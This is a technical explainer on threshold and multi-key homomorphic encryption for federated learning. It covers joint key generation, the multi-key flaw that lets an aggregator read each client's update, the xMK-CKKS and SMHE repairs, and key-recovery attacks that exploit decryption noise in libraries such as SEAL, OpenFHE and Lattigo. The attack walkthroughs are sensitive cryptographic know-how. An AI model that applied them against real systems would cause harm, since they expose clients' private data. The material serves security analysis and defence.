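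This is consistent with the guarantee, because Morona-Mínguez and colleagues define input privacy to mean that the adversary learns nothing about the honest clients' updates beyond what follows from the colluders' inputs and the output. When only one client is honest, its whole update follows from these, so security against L − 1 colluders guarantees very little.

The guarantee protects honest clients much better when there are several of them. If hospital 4 alone colludes with the cloud company, they learn only the sum of the other nine updates. If seven hospitals collude with it, they learn only the sum of the remaining three. With a shared key, they would learn every update separately in both cases.

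Sharing the key protects individual updates as long as the clients decrypt only totals. Like a key authority, they can't tell an encrypted total from one client's encrypted update, so an aggregator that broke the protocol could still trick them into decrypting a single update.

### Who reads the total

If the clients send their partial decryptions to the aggregator as they are, the aggregator can add them to c₀ and read the new model. This gives less privacy than the shared-key systems, where the aggregator could not read even the total. It would be unacceptable to a group like BatchCrypt's, which wanted only the participants to see the model.

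One remedy is for a client to keep its partial decryption to itself. In the toy example, the aggregator adds client 1's 1,111 to 2,291 and gets the ciphertext (3,402, 3,703), which only client 2 can decrypt. Client 2 computes 3,402 + 5 × 3,703, which is 1,917 modulo 10,000, and decodes that to 19, as before. Mouchet and colleagues use this method when only one party should learn the result.

For other cases they provide what they call public-key switching. A receiver publishes an ordinary public key (p₀′, p₁′), and each client returns a pair instead of a single value:

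(skᵢ·c₁ + uᵢ·p₀′ + noise, uᵢ·p₁′ + noise).

Each client's pair is its partial decryption, encrypted under the receiver's key. The aggregator adds up the pairs and adds c₀ to the first part. The result is the total encrypted under the receiver's key, so the aggregator still cannot read it. The receiver does not need to be online or hold a share of the key.

The clients could even use one ordinary key pair for this purpose and each hold a copy of the secret key. Sharing this key is much less dangerous than sharing one that decrypts the updates, because an aggregator that obtained it could read the totals but not the individual updates, which the clients encrypt under the collective key.

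The clients also don't have to hold the shares themselves. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives them to a few servers, on the grounds that joint decryption by a large number of clients would be infeasible. This spares the clients the extra work in each round, but they lose the veto and have to trust that the servers won't all collude to expose their updates.

### Why not let a dealer make the shares?

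A trusted dealer could do the setup alone. It would generate an ordinary secret key s, choose L − 1 random polynomials as shares, set the last share so that all L add up to s, send each client its share and delete everything. Decryption would work as before. A minor advantage is that s stays as small as a single-key secret, so the noise from the key does not grow with the number of clients.

However, the dealer has the complete key while it does this. If it keeps a copy, or a thief takes one, there is again a single point of compromise. The clients cannot check that the dealer deleted the key. The dealer also needs a private channel to each client, which joint key generation does not require.

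A dealer that actually deletes the key is still much safer than ten permanent copies, because a thief would have minutes rather than years to steal it. Many federations accept a similar arrangement. In *Secure and resilient federated learning*, Wang (2024) describes encryption-based systems as relying on a trusted third party to distribute keys and counts this among the obstacles to practical use. Wang's own design replaces the third party with a "federated key generation" step.

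With RLWE there is little reason to accept the risk of using a dealer. Without one, each client publishes one polynomial, once, and with a 50-bit modulus and n = 4,096 it takes up about 26 kilobytes. An encrypted update in the earlier example takes up around 200 megabytes, and each client sends one every round. The dealer's only technical advantage in this setting is that it saves five bits of modulus.

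The clients still have to agree on the seed for p₁, but the seed is public, so a thief gains nothing by having it. Asharov and colleagues make the same point about their scheme, where a trusted party has to choose only the common random string and each party can then make its own keys.

### If the server has to multiply

Averaging needs only addition, so the setup described so far is enough for it. Some federations may want the aggregator to compute more, such as a median, which limits the damage one bad update can do. That involves multiplying ciphertexts, and the product of two ciphertexts has three parts instead of two. Decrypting the third part requires sk². To get back to two parts, the aggregator needs a relinearisation key, a public value that is roughly an encryption of sk² under sk.

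No client can make this alone. In the toy example, sk² = (3 + 5)² = 9 + 25 + 2 × (3 × 5). Client 1 can supply the 9 and client 2 the 25, but neither can compute 3 × 5 without the other's share.

Mouchet and colleagues generate the relinearisation key in two rounds. In the first, each client publishes a masked version of its share, and the sum of these is a masked version of sk. In the second, each client multiplies that sum by its own share and publishes the result with fresh noise. Added together, the results contain sk₁·sk + … + sk_L·sk, which is sk². The masks cancel in the final sum, up to some noise, leaving a key with the form of an ordinary relinearisation key. The earlier method of Asharov and colleagues also needed a second round, but it left much more noise in the key.

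These extra keys are large, and Mouchet and colleagues found that generating them accounts for most of the network traffic in the setup. A federation that only averages can skip them.

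## Can each client keep its own independent key?

With a collective public key, nobody can encrypt until every client has published its part of the key. Multi-key homomorphic encryption (multi-key HE) removes that step. Each client independently generates an ordinary key pair and encrypts under its own public key. The server computes directly on ciphertexts made under different keys, and every client whose data went into the result must help decrypt it.

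Independent keys seem well suited to a federation whose members come and go, but the simplest way to use multi-key HE for averaging lets the aggregator read every client's update without colluding with anyone. One of the two main fixes effectively turns the scheme back into threshold HE. The other keeps the keys independent but has more overhead and protects less well against collusion.

### Computing on strangers' data

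López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan introduced the idea in *On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2014, first presented in 2012). They imagined a cloud server storing many people's encrypted data. Once the data had arrived, the server could choose any set of users and compute any function on their data, and neither it nor the other users would see anyone's inputs. Users would not need to know about one another when they encrypted.

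Their scheme relied on a less standard assumption than RLWE. Several later designs used LWE, but each of their very large ciphertexts held only one bit. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, put the traffic of one such design at 33 gigabytes per training iteration for a small neural network with about 109,000 weights. Newer schemes need 7 megabytes per iteration.

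In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (2019), Chen, Dai and colleagues built multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS and gave the first practical implementation of a multi-key scheme with packing.

### One component for each key

Client i has a secret key sᵢ and encrypts its update as an ordinary pair (c₀,ᵢ, c₁,ᵢ). Decryption computes c₀,ᵢ + c₁,ᵢ·sᵢ. The aggregator can add the first parts together, but it must keep the second parts separate because each is multiplied by a different key.

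So the aggregator first expands each ciphertext to L + 1 components. It puts c₀,ᵢ in the first position and c₁,ᵢ in the position that belongs to client i, and fills the rest with zeros. Adding the expanded ciphertexts gives

(c₀,₁ + … + c₀,_L, c₁,₁, c₁,₂, …, c₁,_L),

which decrypts under the list of keys (1, s₁, …, s_L):

(c₀,₁ + … + c₀,_L) + c₁,₁·s₁ + … + c₁,_L·s_L = Δ·(sum of the updates) + noise.

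A new client adds one more component, and nobody else has to change anything, but the encrypted total grows with the number of keys. For the 16,384,000-weight update described earlier, each component takes 92 megabytes, so the total is about 1 gigabyte for ten clients and 9 gigabytes for a hundred, compared with 184 megabytes under a single key. The growth mainly affects the server, because a client needs only its own component to help with decryption and its download doesn't have to grow.

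Size becomes a serious problem with multiplication. With ten clients, the product of two encrypted totals has 11 × 11 = 121 pieces, and decrypting it requires products of secret keys such as s₁·s₂. Threshold HE needed two rounds of messages to handle these key products. Chen and colleagues found a way for each client to do its part without communicating with the others.

Client i picks a small temporary secret rᵢ. It publishes rᵢ encrypted under its own key, along with the value rᵢ·p₁ + sᵢ plus noise. When client j's key multiplies that value during decryption, the result is sᵢ·sⱼ + rᵢ·sⱼ·p₁. The server needs only the first term. Client j's public key contains roughly −sⱼ·p₁, which the server multiplies by the encrypted rᵢ to get −rᵢ·sⱼ·p₁ and cancel the second term. The real scheme also splits the large numbers into digits to limit noise.

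The cancellation works only if both clients used the same p₁, which is a public random polynomial. They don't need joint key generation, and for addition alone they don't need the same polynomial either.

In Chen and colleagues' tests at n = 8,192, multiplying two ciphertexts that involved four parties took 116 milliseconds with BFV and 67 with CKKS. The time grew with the square of the number of parties. Kim, Kwak and colleagues' successor scheme, described in *Asymptotically Faster Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption from Homomorphic Gadget Decomposition* (2023), reduced this to roughly linear growth.

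### How the aggregator reads every update

Averaging needs none of that machinery because it only uses addition. But addition leaves each client's second part exactly as the client sent it, which breaks the scheme.

To decrypt the total, client i computes c₁,ᵢ·sᵢ, adds some noise and sends the result to the aggregator. The aggregator already has c₀,ᵢ, because client i uploaded it. It can therefore compute

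c₀,ᵢ + (c₁,ᵢ·sᵢ + noise) = Δ·(client i's update) + noise.

The problem appears when the two clients from the threshold example each encrypt under their own public key, with the same modulus of 10,000, scale of 100 and p₁ of 1,234.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 3 | 5 | not combined |
| Public value p₀,ᵢ | 6,299 | 3,831 | not combined |
| Update | 12 | 7 | 19 |
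| Ciphertext | (7,500, 1,234) | (8,362, 2,469) | (5,862, 1,234, 2,469) |
| Partial decryption | 3,704 | 2,344 | 6,048 |

Client 1's partial decryption is 3 × 1,234 plus noise of 2, which is 3,704. The aggregator adds both partial decryptions to 5,862 and gets 11,910, or 1,910 modulo 10,000, which decodes to the correct total of 19. But the aggregator can also add client 1's partial decryption alone to client 1's own first part, 7,500. That gives 11,204, or 1,204 modulo 10,000, which decodes to client 1's update, 12. The same calculation for client 2 gives 706, which decodes to its update, 7.

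This is worse than one shared key, because a semi-honest aggregator gets everything it needs by running the protocol. With a shared key, it would have to find a client willing to hand over a copy.

Adding more noise to the partial decryptions doesn't help. The clients' combined noise has to stay below half of Δ or the sum of the updates will be wrong, so one client's noise alone will almost always be small enough for the aggregator to read that client's update. The clients could instead encrypt their partial decryptions under a second key that they all share, so that they see only the combined value. But an aggregator that got a copy of that key from any one client could decrypt the partial decryptions separately, which is the same weakness that single-key HE has.

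Ma, Naas and colleagues pointed out this flaw, with the same equation, in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption*, a preprint dated April 2021. Four years later, Wu and colleagues presented it as a newly identified vulnerability and analysed it in more detail. They cite Ma and colleagues for the threshold scheme against which they compare their own, but not as the source of the observation.

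Wu and colleagues say that two systems from 2024 inherit the flaw: a federated-learning architecture by Hao and colleagues and a distributed Gaussian-process system by Nawaz and colleagues. If Wu and colleagues are right, researchers were still building on the unrepaired scheme three years after the warning.

### The first repair: add up the public keys

Ma and colleagues call their repaired scheme xMK-CKKS. It is the scheme that Ayli and Harris adapted to wireless channels. Each client still draws its own secret sᵢ and publishes bᵢ = −sᵢ·p₁ + eᵢ, but all the clients encrypt under the sum b = b₁ + … + b_L. The aggregator can then add the second parts as well as the first, so the total is a pair (C₀, C₁) however many clients there are. Each client returns

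Dᵢ = sᵢ·C₁ + noise,

and adding these values to C₀ gives the sum of the updates, just as in threshold HE.

The old attack fails because Dᵢ now applies to C₁, which mixes every client's randomness, instead of to client i's own ciphertext. In the threshold example, client 1 sent (1,331, 1,234) and its partial decryption of the total was 1,111. Adding 1,331 and 1,111 gives 2,442, which decodes to a meaningless 24.

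But b is a collective public key, so the clients can no longer encrypt independently. The procedure is the same as the threshold scheme from the previous section. Wu and colleagues classify xMK-CKKS as threshold HE, which seems right.

It also has the same limit on collusion. Ma and colleagues claim protection as long as at least two devices do not collude with the aggregator. They tested the scheme on ten small Jetson Nano computers that trained a model to detect falls by elderly people. Uploading the 492 encrypted weights took 87 kilobytes, and joint decryption roughly doubled the traffic by adding 86 kilobytes per round.

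The weakness is the noise in Dᵢ, called smudging noise, which has to hide the client's key. The 2021 preprint says only that this noise has a larger variance than the ordinary noise. The journal version, *Privacy-preserving federated learning based on multi-key homomorphic encryption* (2022), draws the noise in Dᵢ from the ordinary noise distribution, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so that version has no smudging noise.

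Ma and colleagues set out to repair the 2019 version of multi-key BFV. That version draws this noise from a wider distribution to stop the partial decryptions from leaking the key, according to *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Threshold Re-Encryption* by Nakashima, Sugizaki and colleagues. In fixing the leak of the updates, Ma and colleagues may have reopened a leak of the keys. An implementer could fix this by adding more noise, but would then need a larger modulus.

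### The second repair: masks that cancel between clients

Wu and colleagues designed SMHE (Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption) to keep the clients' keys independent. Each client sends extra material with its ciphertext, and the aggregator uses it to hide the individual updates inside the total.

Take two clients, and again write bᵢ for client i's public value. Client 1 picks a small random r₁ and sends two extra items:

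- Z₁, an encryption of zero under its own key, with r₁ as the randomness: (r₁·b₁ + noise, r₁·p₁ + noise).
- Γ₁, an encryption of r₁ under its own key, in a special format.

The aggregator knows both public values. It multiplies Γ₁ by (b₂ − b₁) to get X₁, which decrypts under client 1's key to the mask r₁·(b₂ − b₁).

The cancelling term comes from applying the "wrong" key to Z₁. Under client 2's key, Z₁ decrypts to r₁·b₁ + r₁·p₁·s₂. Since p₁·s₂ is about −b₂, the result is about r₁·(b₁ − b₂), exactly the opposite of the mask. The aggregator therefore adds X₁ to the part of the total that client 1 will decrypt, and Z₁ to the part that client 2 will decrypt. It does the same in reverse with client 2's r₂. Each client's part now contains its update plus a mask:

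client 1: Δm₁ + (r₁ + r₂)·(b₂ − b₁)

client 2: Δm₂ − (r₁ + r₂)·(b₂ − b₁)

Suppose r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 2 in the example. The mask is 3 × (3,831 − 6,299), which is 2,596 modulo 10,000. Ignoring the small extra noise, the aggregator's attack on client 1 now gives 1,204 + 2,596 = 3,800, which decodes to 38. Its attack on client 2 gives 706 − 2,596, which is 8,110 modulo 10,000 and decodes to 81. The aggregator learns nothing from either result, but the two still add up to 1,910 modulo 10,000, which decodes to the same total as before, 19.

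Γ₁ needs its special format because b₂ − b₁ is a large, random-looking polynomial, and multiplying an ordinary encryption by it would amplify the noise enough to make the message unrecoverable. Client 1 instead encrypts the product of r₁ and each of several fixed constants. The aggregator splits b₂ − b₁ into small digits, multiplies each encryption by its matching digit, and adds the results. For example, given encryptions of r₁, 10r₁, 100r₁ and 1,000r₁, it could compute an encryption of 4,321r₁ by multiplying them by only 1, 2, 3 and 4.

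In SMHE, a client needs only its own key and p₁ to make Z and Γ, so it can encrypt without knowing who else will take part. xMK-CKKS lacks this independence.

With more than two clients, Wu and colleagues arrange them in a ring and mask each one against its two neighbours. Their security proof assumes that all the clients are honest. A neighbour that colludes with the aggregator can decrypt the client's Z with its own key and remove the mask between them. If both neighbours collude, the aggregator can read the client's update, no matter how many other clients are honest. With ten hospitals in random order, two colluders have a 22% chance of sitting on either side of a third hospital. Under a collective public key, the same two would learn only the sum of the other eight updates. Masking each client against all the others should prevent two neighbours from exposing its update, and Wu and colleagues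 already have an operation that combines many public keys in one step.

Under the definitions of X and Z, the masks in the ring cancel between neighbours, as in the two-client case. One line of the paper's derivation instead has each client's masks cancelling within that client's own part, which would expose the updates again. This looks like a mistake in the write-up, not in the scheme.

SMHE has the same noise problem as xMK-CKKS. Wu and colleagues describe the noise in the partial decryptions as a draw from the secret-key distribution, which in their tests has coefficients of 0 or 1. Taken literally, that is even less than the ordinary noise. Neither repair, as published, adds enough smudging noise to protect the clients' keys.

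### What the masks cost

Wu and colleagues compared SMHE with the unrepaired multi-key scheme and with a threshold scheme based on Ma and colleagues' work. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST digits and a reduced version of AlexNet, with 1.25 million weights, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They estimated total training time with ten clients from the number of iterations and the bandwidth.

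| | Unrepaired multi-key | Threshold | SMHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per iteration, small network | 7 MB | 7 MB | 16 MB |
| Traffic per iteration, AlexNet | 76.5 MB | 76.5 MB | 139.5 MB |
| Server time per iteration, small network | 0.97 s | 0.96 s | 2.17 s |
| Server time per iteration, AlexNet | 31.23 s | 32.58 s | 38.22 s |
| Estimated time to train AlexNet | 180 hours | 194 hours | 232 hours |

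The SMHE paper describes the overhead as less than double. That holds for AlexNet, but the small network needed 2.3 times the traffic and 2.2 times the server time. SMHE hardly changed accuracy. AlexNet reached 73.84% with it and 74.01% without encryption.

The traffic figures look low for the scheme as described. With the test's settings, Γ consists of eight pairs of polynomials and Z of one more, while the encrypted update is a single pair. A fresh mask for every ciphertext should therefore make the upload about ten times larger before any compression. Wu and colleagues borrow a packing technique from earlier work, which may explain part of the gap. Using one mask for several ciphertexts would also explain it, but that would be unsafe, because the aggregator could subtract one masked block of weights from another, cancel the mask and learn the difference between the blocks. Anyone planning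 to use SMHE should check the code for mask reuse before relying on the figures.

*FheFL* (Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to sum updates under independent keys, in which each client masks its key so that the server learns only the sum of all the keys.

### When independent keys are worth having

Wu and colleagues argue for independent keys mainly because they are more flexible than a threshold scheme, which fixes its participants during setup. In one test with 50 clients, they excluded up to half. SMHE still trained the small network to above 85% accuracy. The threshold version needed 80% of the clients to decrypt, and its accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing once too many were missing.

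The comparison slightly understates the flexibility of threshold HE. When every client must help to decrypt, a hospital can join or leave between rounds without a new setup. The aggregator adds or subtracts that hospital's public value and announces the new sum, and the other hospitals keep their shares. Changing the group is harder once the clients have encrypted under the collective key.

That advantage is narrow in averaging, because an update is useful for one round and the aggregator usually knows who is taking part when the round starts. Clients with independent keys also still need to be online for decryption. If a hospital uploads its update and then loses its connection, SMHE's aggregator has to rebuild the total without that update and ask the remaining clients for new partial decryptions. Nakashima and colleagues avoid this by having each client split a re-encryption key among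 several proxy servers, which convert the encrypted result so that one receiver can decrypt it. The receiver and all the proxies would have to collude to recover a client's key. Clients no longer have to stay online, but the federation has to find proxies it trusts.

For ten hospitals that average their weights every round, a collective public key with proper smudging noise is the better choice. It gives smaller totals and stronger protection against collusion, and the hospitals need to coordinate only when membership changes.

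Independent keys make more sense when the parties barely know each other, or when the same encrypted data will serve many different computations. Chen and colleagues demonstrated such a case, in which one party encrypts a trained image classifier, another encrypts an image, and a cloud server runs the classifier on the image without reading either. Classifying an MNIST digit took about 1.8 seconds. A company could encrypt its model once and serve many customers without making a new joint key with each of them. The server can store ciphertexts under any number of keys, and the resources each computation needs depend only on the parties whose data it uses.

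## What can decrypted results reveal about the key?

Splitting the key stops anyone from holding all of it, but the clients still use it in every round and see the decrypted result, which contains some information about the key. In a badly configured system, a single decrypted total can be enough to reconstruct the whole secret key, however carefully the clients divided it.

### One decrypted total can be enough

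In the two-client example, with a modulus of 10,000 and a scale of 100, the shares 3 and 5 add up to a secret key of 8, and the encrypted total was (2,291, 3,703). Someone who holds the whole key and decrypts that total with CKKS computes 2,291 + 8 × 3,703 = 31,915, which is 1,915 modulo 10,000. Dividing by 100 gives 19.15. The true total is 19, and the extra 0.15 is noise.

Now give 19.15 to the aggregator, which already has the ciphertext. It multiplies by 100 to get back to 1,915 and writes

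2,291 + 3,703·s = 1,915 (modulo 10,000).

The only solution is s = 8. Equations like this one are hard to solve only because of the noise, and the decrypted CKKS result includes that noise. The aggregator doesn't need to know the correct total. In a real scheme, which uses polynomials, one ciphertext gives n equations for the n coefficients of s, and an attacker may need a few more ciphertexts if those equations have several solutions.

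Li and Micciancio published this attack in 2021 and showed that it worked on most mainstream CKKS libraries. The attack is why, as noted earlier, the aggregator in single-key HE must never receive the decrypted result. If a federation with one shared CKKS key published its model at full precision, the aggregator could calculate the key and decrypt every update it had saved.

The usual security guarantee for HE, called IND-CPA, is silent about this. It promises that an attacker who sees only ciphertexts can't tell which of two chosen messages one of them contains. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger notion, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. It takes the form of a game that begins with a hidden coin flip. The attacker can do three things, as often as it likes:

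- submit a pair of messages and receive an encryption of the left one or the right one, depending on the coin;
- ask for a computation on ciphertexts it has already received;
- ask for the decryption of any of these ciphertexts, provided that the left and right messages would lead to the same answer.

A coin flip decides which of two messages is encrypted, and the scheme is secure if the attacker can't guess the flip noticeably better than chance. The attacker can't submit malformed ciphertexts and sees only decrypted results that it could have computed itself. Exact results would therefore give it no new information, but CKKS results contain a small error that reveals the key.

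### Why exact schemes looked safe

In the example, BFV would have returned 19 instead of 19.15. The aggregator would learn only that the value before rounding was between 1,850 and 1,950, which does not help it solve for s. Li and Micciancio proved that an exact scheme with IND-CPA security also has IND-CPA-D security, as long as the probability of a wrong decryption is negligible. For about three years, cryptographers took this to mean that only CKKS had this problem.

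In early 2024, two teams showed that the condition in that proof fails in practice. The toy example shows how. An attacker encrypts zero under the collective public key (130, 1,234) and gets (131, 1,234), which has noise of 3, although the attacker doesn't know that yet. It adds the ciphertext to itself repeatedly and asks for decryptions. Sixteen copies have noise of 48, which rounds to 0. Seventeen copies have noise of 51, which rounds to 1, a wrong answer. So the original noise must lie between 50/17 and 50/16, and the only whole number in that range is 3. The attacker now has

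131 + 1,234·s = 3 (modulo 10,000),

whose only small solution is again 8.

Checri, Sirdey and colleagues use this method in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes* (2024), which concerns fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the kind that supports any computation. They find the tipping point by doubling the ciphertext until it decrypts wrongly, then repeatedly halving the range. When messages are single bits, positive and negative noise cause the same error, so the team also compares pairs of ciphertexts to find ones whose noise has the same sign. After collecting n of these, they solve one set of equations assuming positive noise and another assuming negative noise, and keep the key that decrypts correctly.

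*Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut that adds together about Δ copies of a ciphertext, where Δ is the factor that scales the message. In the example, each copy has noise of 3, so 100 copies have noise of 300, which decrypts to 3 as if it were the message. One decryption request reveals the noise in all n coefficients. The attack broke OpenFHE's BFV with n = 4,096 and 44 doublings.

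The attack works because libraries usually estimate noise as if the ciphertexts they add were independent. Independent noise partly cancels, so adding 2⁴⁴ ciphertexts should increase the noise only about 2²² times. But adding 2⁴⁴ copies of the same ciphertext increases it exactly 2⁴⁴ times. By the usual estimate, the OpenFHE attack had about a 2⁻²²⁷ chance of causing a wrong decryption, but it caused one every time.

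Checri and colleagues tested their own attack on several libraries, using a laptop.

| Library | Scheme | Ring size n | Decryptions requested | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | BFV | 4,096 | 664,000 | 1 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE | BFV | 8,192 | 3.4 million | 19 min 30 s |
| Lattigo | BFV | 4,096 | 1.07 million | 6 min 40 s |
| Lattigo, key split among 5 parties | BFV | 4,096 | 1.14 million | 18 min 20 s |
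| TFHElib | TFHE, for bits and small integers | 1,024 | 223,000 | 0.4 s |
| HElib | BGV, a relative of BFV | 8,096 | not applicable | attack failed |

The attack failed against HElib because the library already kept a running estimate of each ciphertext's noise and blocked decryption when the estimate got too high. Checri and colleagues recommend a stricter version of this safeguard, which would make the chance of a wrong decryption negligible rather than just very small.

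Cheon and colleagues also attacked TFHE-rs, another library. Decryption errors are so rare under its default settings that a single processor thread would need more than 300 years to produce enough of them, so the team simulated the errors and recovered the full key from fewer than 256. Against weakened settings with an error rate of about 1%, they ran the real attack and recovered 597 of the 600 key coefficients.

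### Why a split key is more exposed

Someone who outsources a computation under a single key can keep the results private, so IND-CPA may be enough. In threshold HE, decryption is meant to show the result to several parties. Cheon and colleagues call access to decryptions "the default option" there, and prove that any IND-CPA-D attack on a scheme carries over to its threshold version. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt any key-holders.

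The position is actually worse than this, because rounding no longer protects BFV. Clients round only after they combine their partial decryptions, so anyone who sees all of these sees the unrounded value,

d = Δ·(sum of the updates) + ciphertext noise + smudging noise.

Without the last term, an attacker could solve for the key as easily as with CKKS. The important question is how much smudging noise the clients should add.

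Up to version 4, Lattigo allowed users to set the smudging noise to zero. Version 5 gives this noise a standard deviation of at least 3.2, the same as the ordinary noise in a fresh ciphertext. The five-party attack in the table succeeded against that setting, though it took longer than the attack on a single key.

Lattigo's examples suggest a much larger value, 2³⁰, but this didn't stop the attack either. Checri and colleagues looked for ciphertexts in which the noise was exactly zero. Adding such a ciphertext to itself any number of times leaves the noise at zero, and 2³⁰ is far too small to push a correct answer over the rounding threshold at these parameters. They found 13 among 600 ciphertexts, and each gives an exact equation for the key. The attack needs about 50 times as many ciphertexts as before, which is still practical.

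More generally, no fixed amount of smudging noise can work, because an attacker can enlarge a ciphertext's noise before the clients add their smudging noise. For example, it can encrypt zero, multiply the ciphertext by 2⁵⁰ and get it added to the total. This multiplies the ciphertext's noise by 2⁵⁰ but leaves the smudging noise unchanged. In the tested settings, Δ was about 2⁸⁵, so the enlarged noise fits between the smudging noise and the message. The attacker can then read that noise from d, and the total still decodes correctly.

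Even a client that follows the protocol learns something about the key if the smudging noise is small. The noise in a fresh ciphertext is u·e + e₀ + s·e₁. A client knows the u, e₀ and e₁ it drew for its own ciphertext, so only s and the public key's noise e are unknown. Each coefficient of the decrypted total gives the client a linear equation in those unknowns, with the other clients' noise as error. At n = 4,096 there are 8,192 unknowns, and an update with 16,384,000 weights gives about 16 million equations per round. By a rough calculation, with 32 clients using BFV and smudging noise of 3.2, ordinary regression would recover the collective key in about thirty rounds.

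### Key recovery inside a federation

The 2024 attacks used the abstract game, in which the attacker can request as many decryptions as it wants. A federation decrypts only once per round, and the parties expect the result to be a usable model. Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025) adapted the attacks to that setting in *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*, and showed that the server or a single client, acting alone, can recover the key with "very limited impact" on training progress or the final model's quality.

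Each attacker needs a ciphertext whose message it knows, a way to enlarge the noise, and a view of the result. A client can encrypt zero, multiply the ciphertext by a public constant, upload it with its real update, and read the total with everyone else. The server can do the same with the public key and add its ciphertext directly to the total, but seeing the result is harder. If the clients send their partial decryptions to the server, it sees d every round. Otherwise, it may have to wait until someone publishes the model. Checri and colleagues point out that the clients' behaviour could also reveal a decryption error.

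The small effect on the model is plausible. If the enlarged noise fits in the space below the message, the total doesn't change. If it spills over, it disturbs only the blocks of weights that the attacker used, and an update of 16,384,000 weights at n = 4,096 has 4,000 blocks. With the shortcut of Cheon and colleagues and little or no smudging noise, a server that sees d might need only one block in one round. The clients would then see no drop in accuracy or error message to warn them. Multiplying a ciphertext by 2⁵⁰ does break the protocol, so an attack like this falls outside the semi-honest model that most of these systems assume.

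### How much noise hides the leak

Smudging hides the small noise in a ciphertext by adding a much larger random number. Suppose the noise is 15 and a client adds a whole number drawn evenly from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000. The sum is distributed almost exactly as if the noise had been 0. The two distributions differ only at the ends of the range, and an observer could tell them apart about once in 130,000 tries. Widening the range can make the difference as small as needed.

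Asharov and colleagues introduced smudging for threshold HE in 2012, and security proofs have used it since. Checri and colleagues gave the first concrete attack that it prevents. They recommend Gaussian smudging noise whose variance is 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise, where λ is the security level. Its standard deviation is therefore 2^(λ/2) times larger, or 2⁶⁴ times for λ = 128. Because the smudging noise scales with the ciphertext noise, the software has to track the ciphertext noise, and a client that increases the ciphertext noise also increases the smudging noise that hides it.

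For averaging, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use this to bound the total noise. As before, n is the ring size, L is the number of clients, and B is the largest noise coefficient a client can draw.

1. A fresh ciphertext under a collective public key has noise of at most B·(2nL + 1).
2. The aggregator adds L of them, so the noise in the encrypted total is at most L·B·(2nL + 1).
3. Each client adds smudging noise of up to 2^(λ/2) times that amount, and there are L clients.

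Adding the ciphertext noise to the smudging noise gives

(1 + L·2^(λ/2)) · L·B·(2nL + 1).

With 32 clients, n = 8,192, B = 19.2 and λ = 128, the ciphertext noise is at most 32 × 19.2 × 524,289, or about 322 million (2²⁸). The smudging noise multiplies this by 32 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁶⁹, bringing the total to about 2⁹⁷.

The modulus has to be large enough to hold the message and all the noise. With 20-bit messages, BFV would need a modulus of about 50 bits for the ciphertext noise alone and 119 bits with smudging. A 119-bit modulus is not secure enough at n = 4,096, so this calculation uses n = 8,192. The clients also have to draw random numbers that don't fit into a 64-bit machine word. These changes make every round slower and increase the amount of data sent.

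Checri and colleagues concluded that noise on this scale makes CKKS unattractive for threshold use, because CKKS doesn't round the noise away and the results would lose their precision. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues disagree, because a federation can restore the precision by choosing a larger Δ. With Δ = 2¹¹⁸, noise of 2⁹⁷ leaves an error of about 2⁻²¹, and a 120-bit modulus is enough, the same modulus they use for BFV at similar precision. Their answer is convincing for averaging, which doesn't require multiplying ciphertexts.

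### Does a federation need that much?

IND-CPA-D lets the attacker choose any computation the scheme can handle, so parameters that satisfy it must hide the noise in every such computation, including ones that no federation would run. Alexandru, Al Badawi, Micciancio and Polyakov argued in 2024 that this makes the parameters impractically large. They proposed a relaxed notion, application-aware IND-CPA-D, in which users declare in advance what they will compute and the parameters have to be secure only for those computations. Micciancio co-authored the 2021 attack, and he, Al Badawi and Polyakov co-authored the paper that introduced OpenFHE, one of the affected libraries, so the proposal reflects how some of the people behind OpenFHE think others should configure it.

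In federated averaging, the declared computation is a sum of L fresh ciphertexts. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow this approach, and their bound already reflects it, because 2²⁸ is the noise of a single such sum. The relaxation doesn't reduce the factor of 2⁶⁴, so a federation that declares its computation still ends up at 2⁹⁷.

How far that factor can be reduced depends on how many decryptions an attacker will see. Each one reveals a tiny amount of information about the noise, and 2^λ is large enough to stay secure over an astronomical number of them. A federation that trains a 16,384,000-weight model for 1,000 rounds decrypts about 2³⁴ numbers. If the noise is roughly Gaussian and the smudging variance is 2⁸⁰ times that of the ciphertext noise, a standard inequality from information theory implies that everything the attacker sees during training would improve its odds of telling two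 cases apart by at most about one in 17 million. This smaller factor would shrink the modulus by 24 bits. That seems a reasonable trade for many federations, though perhaps not for one whose records stay sensitive for decades.

The calculation holds only if the clients never decrypt the same ciphertext repeatedly with fresh smudging noise, because an attacker could average the noise away. Averaging a million decryptions would reduce it by a factor of a thousand. *HE-OFT*, the fine-tuning system in which clients convert ciphertexts jointly, analyses this attack for an adversary that controls the server and all but one of the clients needed to decrypt. Threshold schemes that let different groups of clients decrypt raise a related problem.

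The estimate of the ciphertext noise must also be high enough. Cheon and colleagues describe an attack by Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) on CKKS systems that added smudging noise but sized it by average-case estimates. The attackers chose ciphertexts with related noise, which grew faster than estimated. The bound of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoids this problem because it is calculated as if every noise term had its largest possible size and the same sign.

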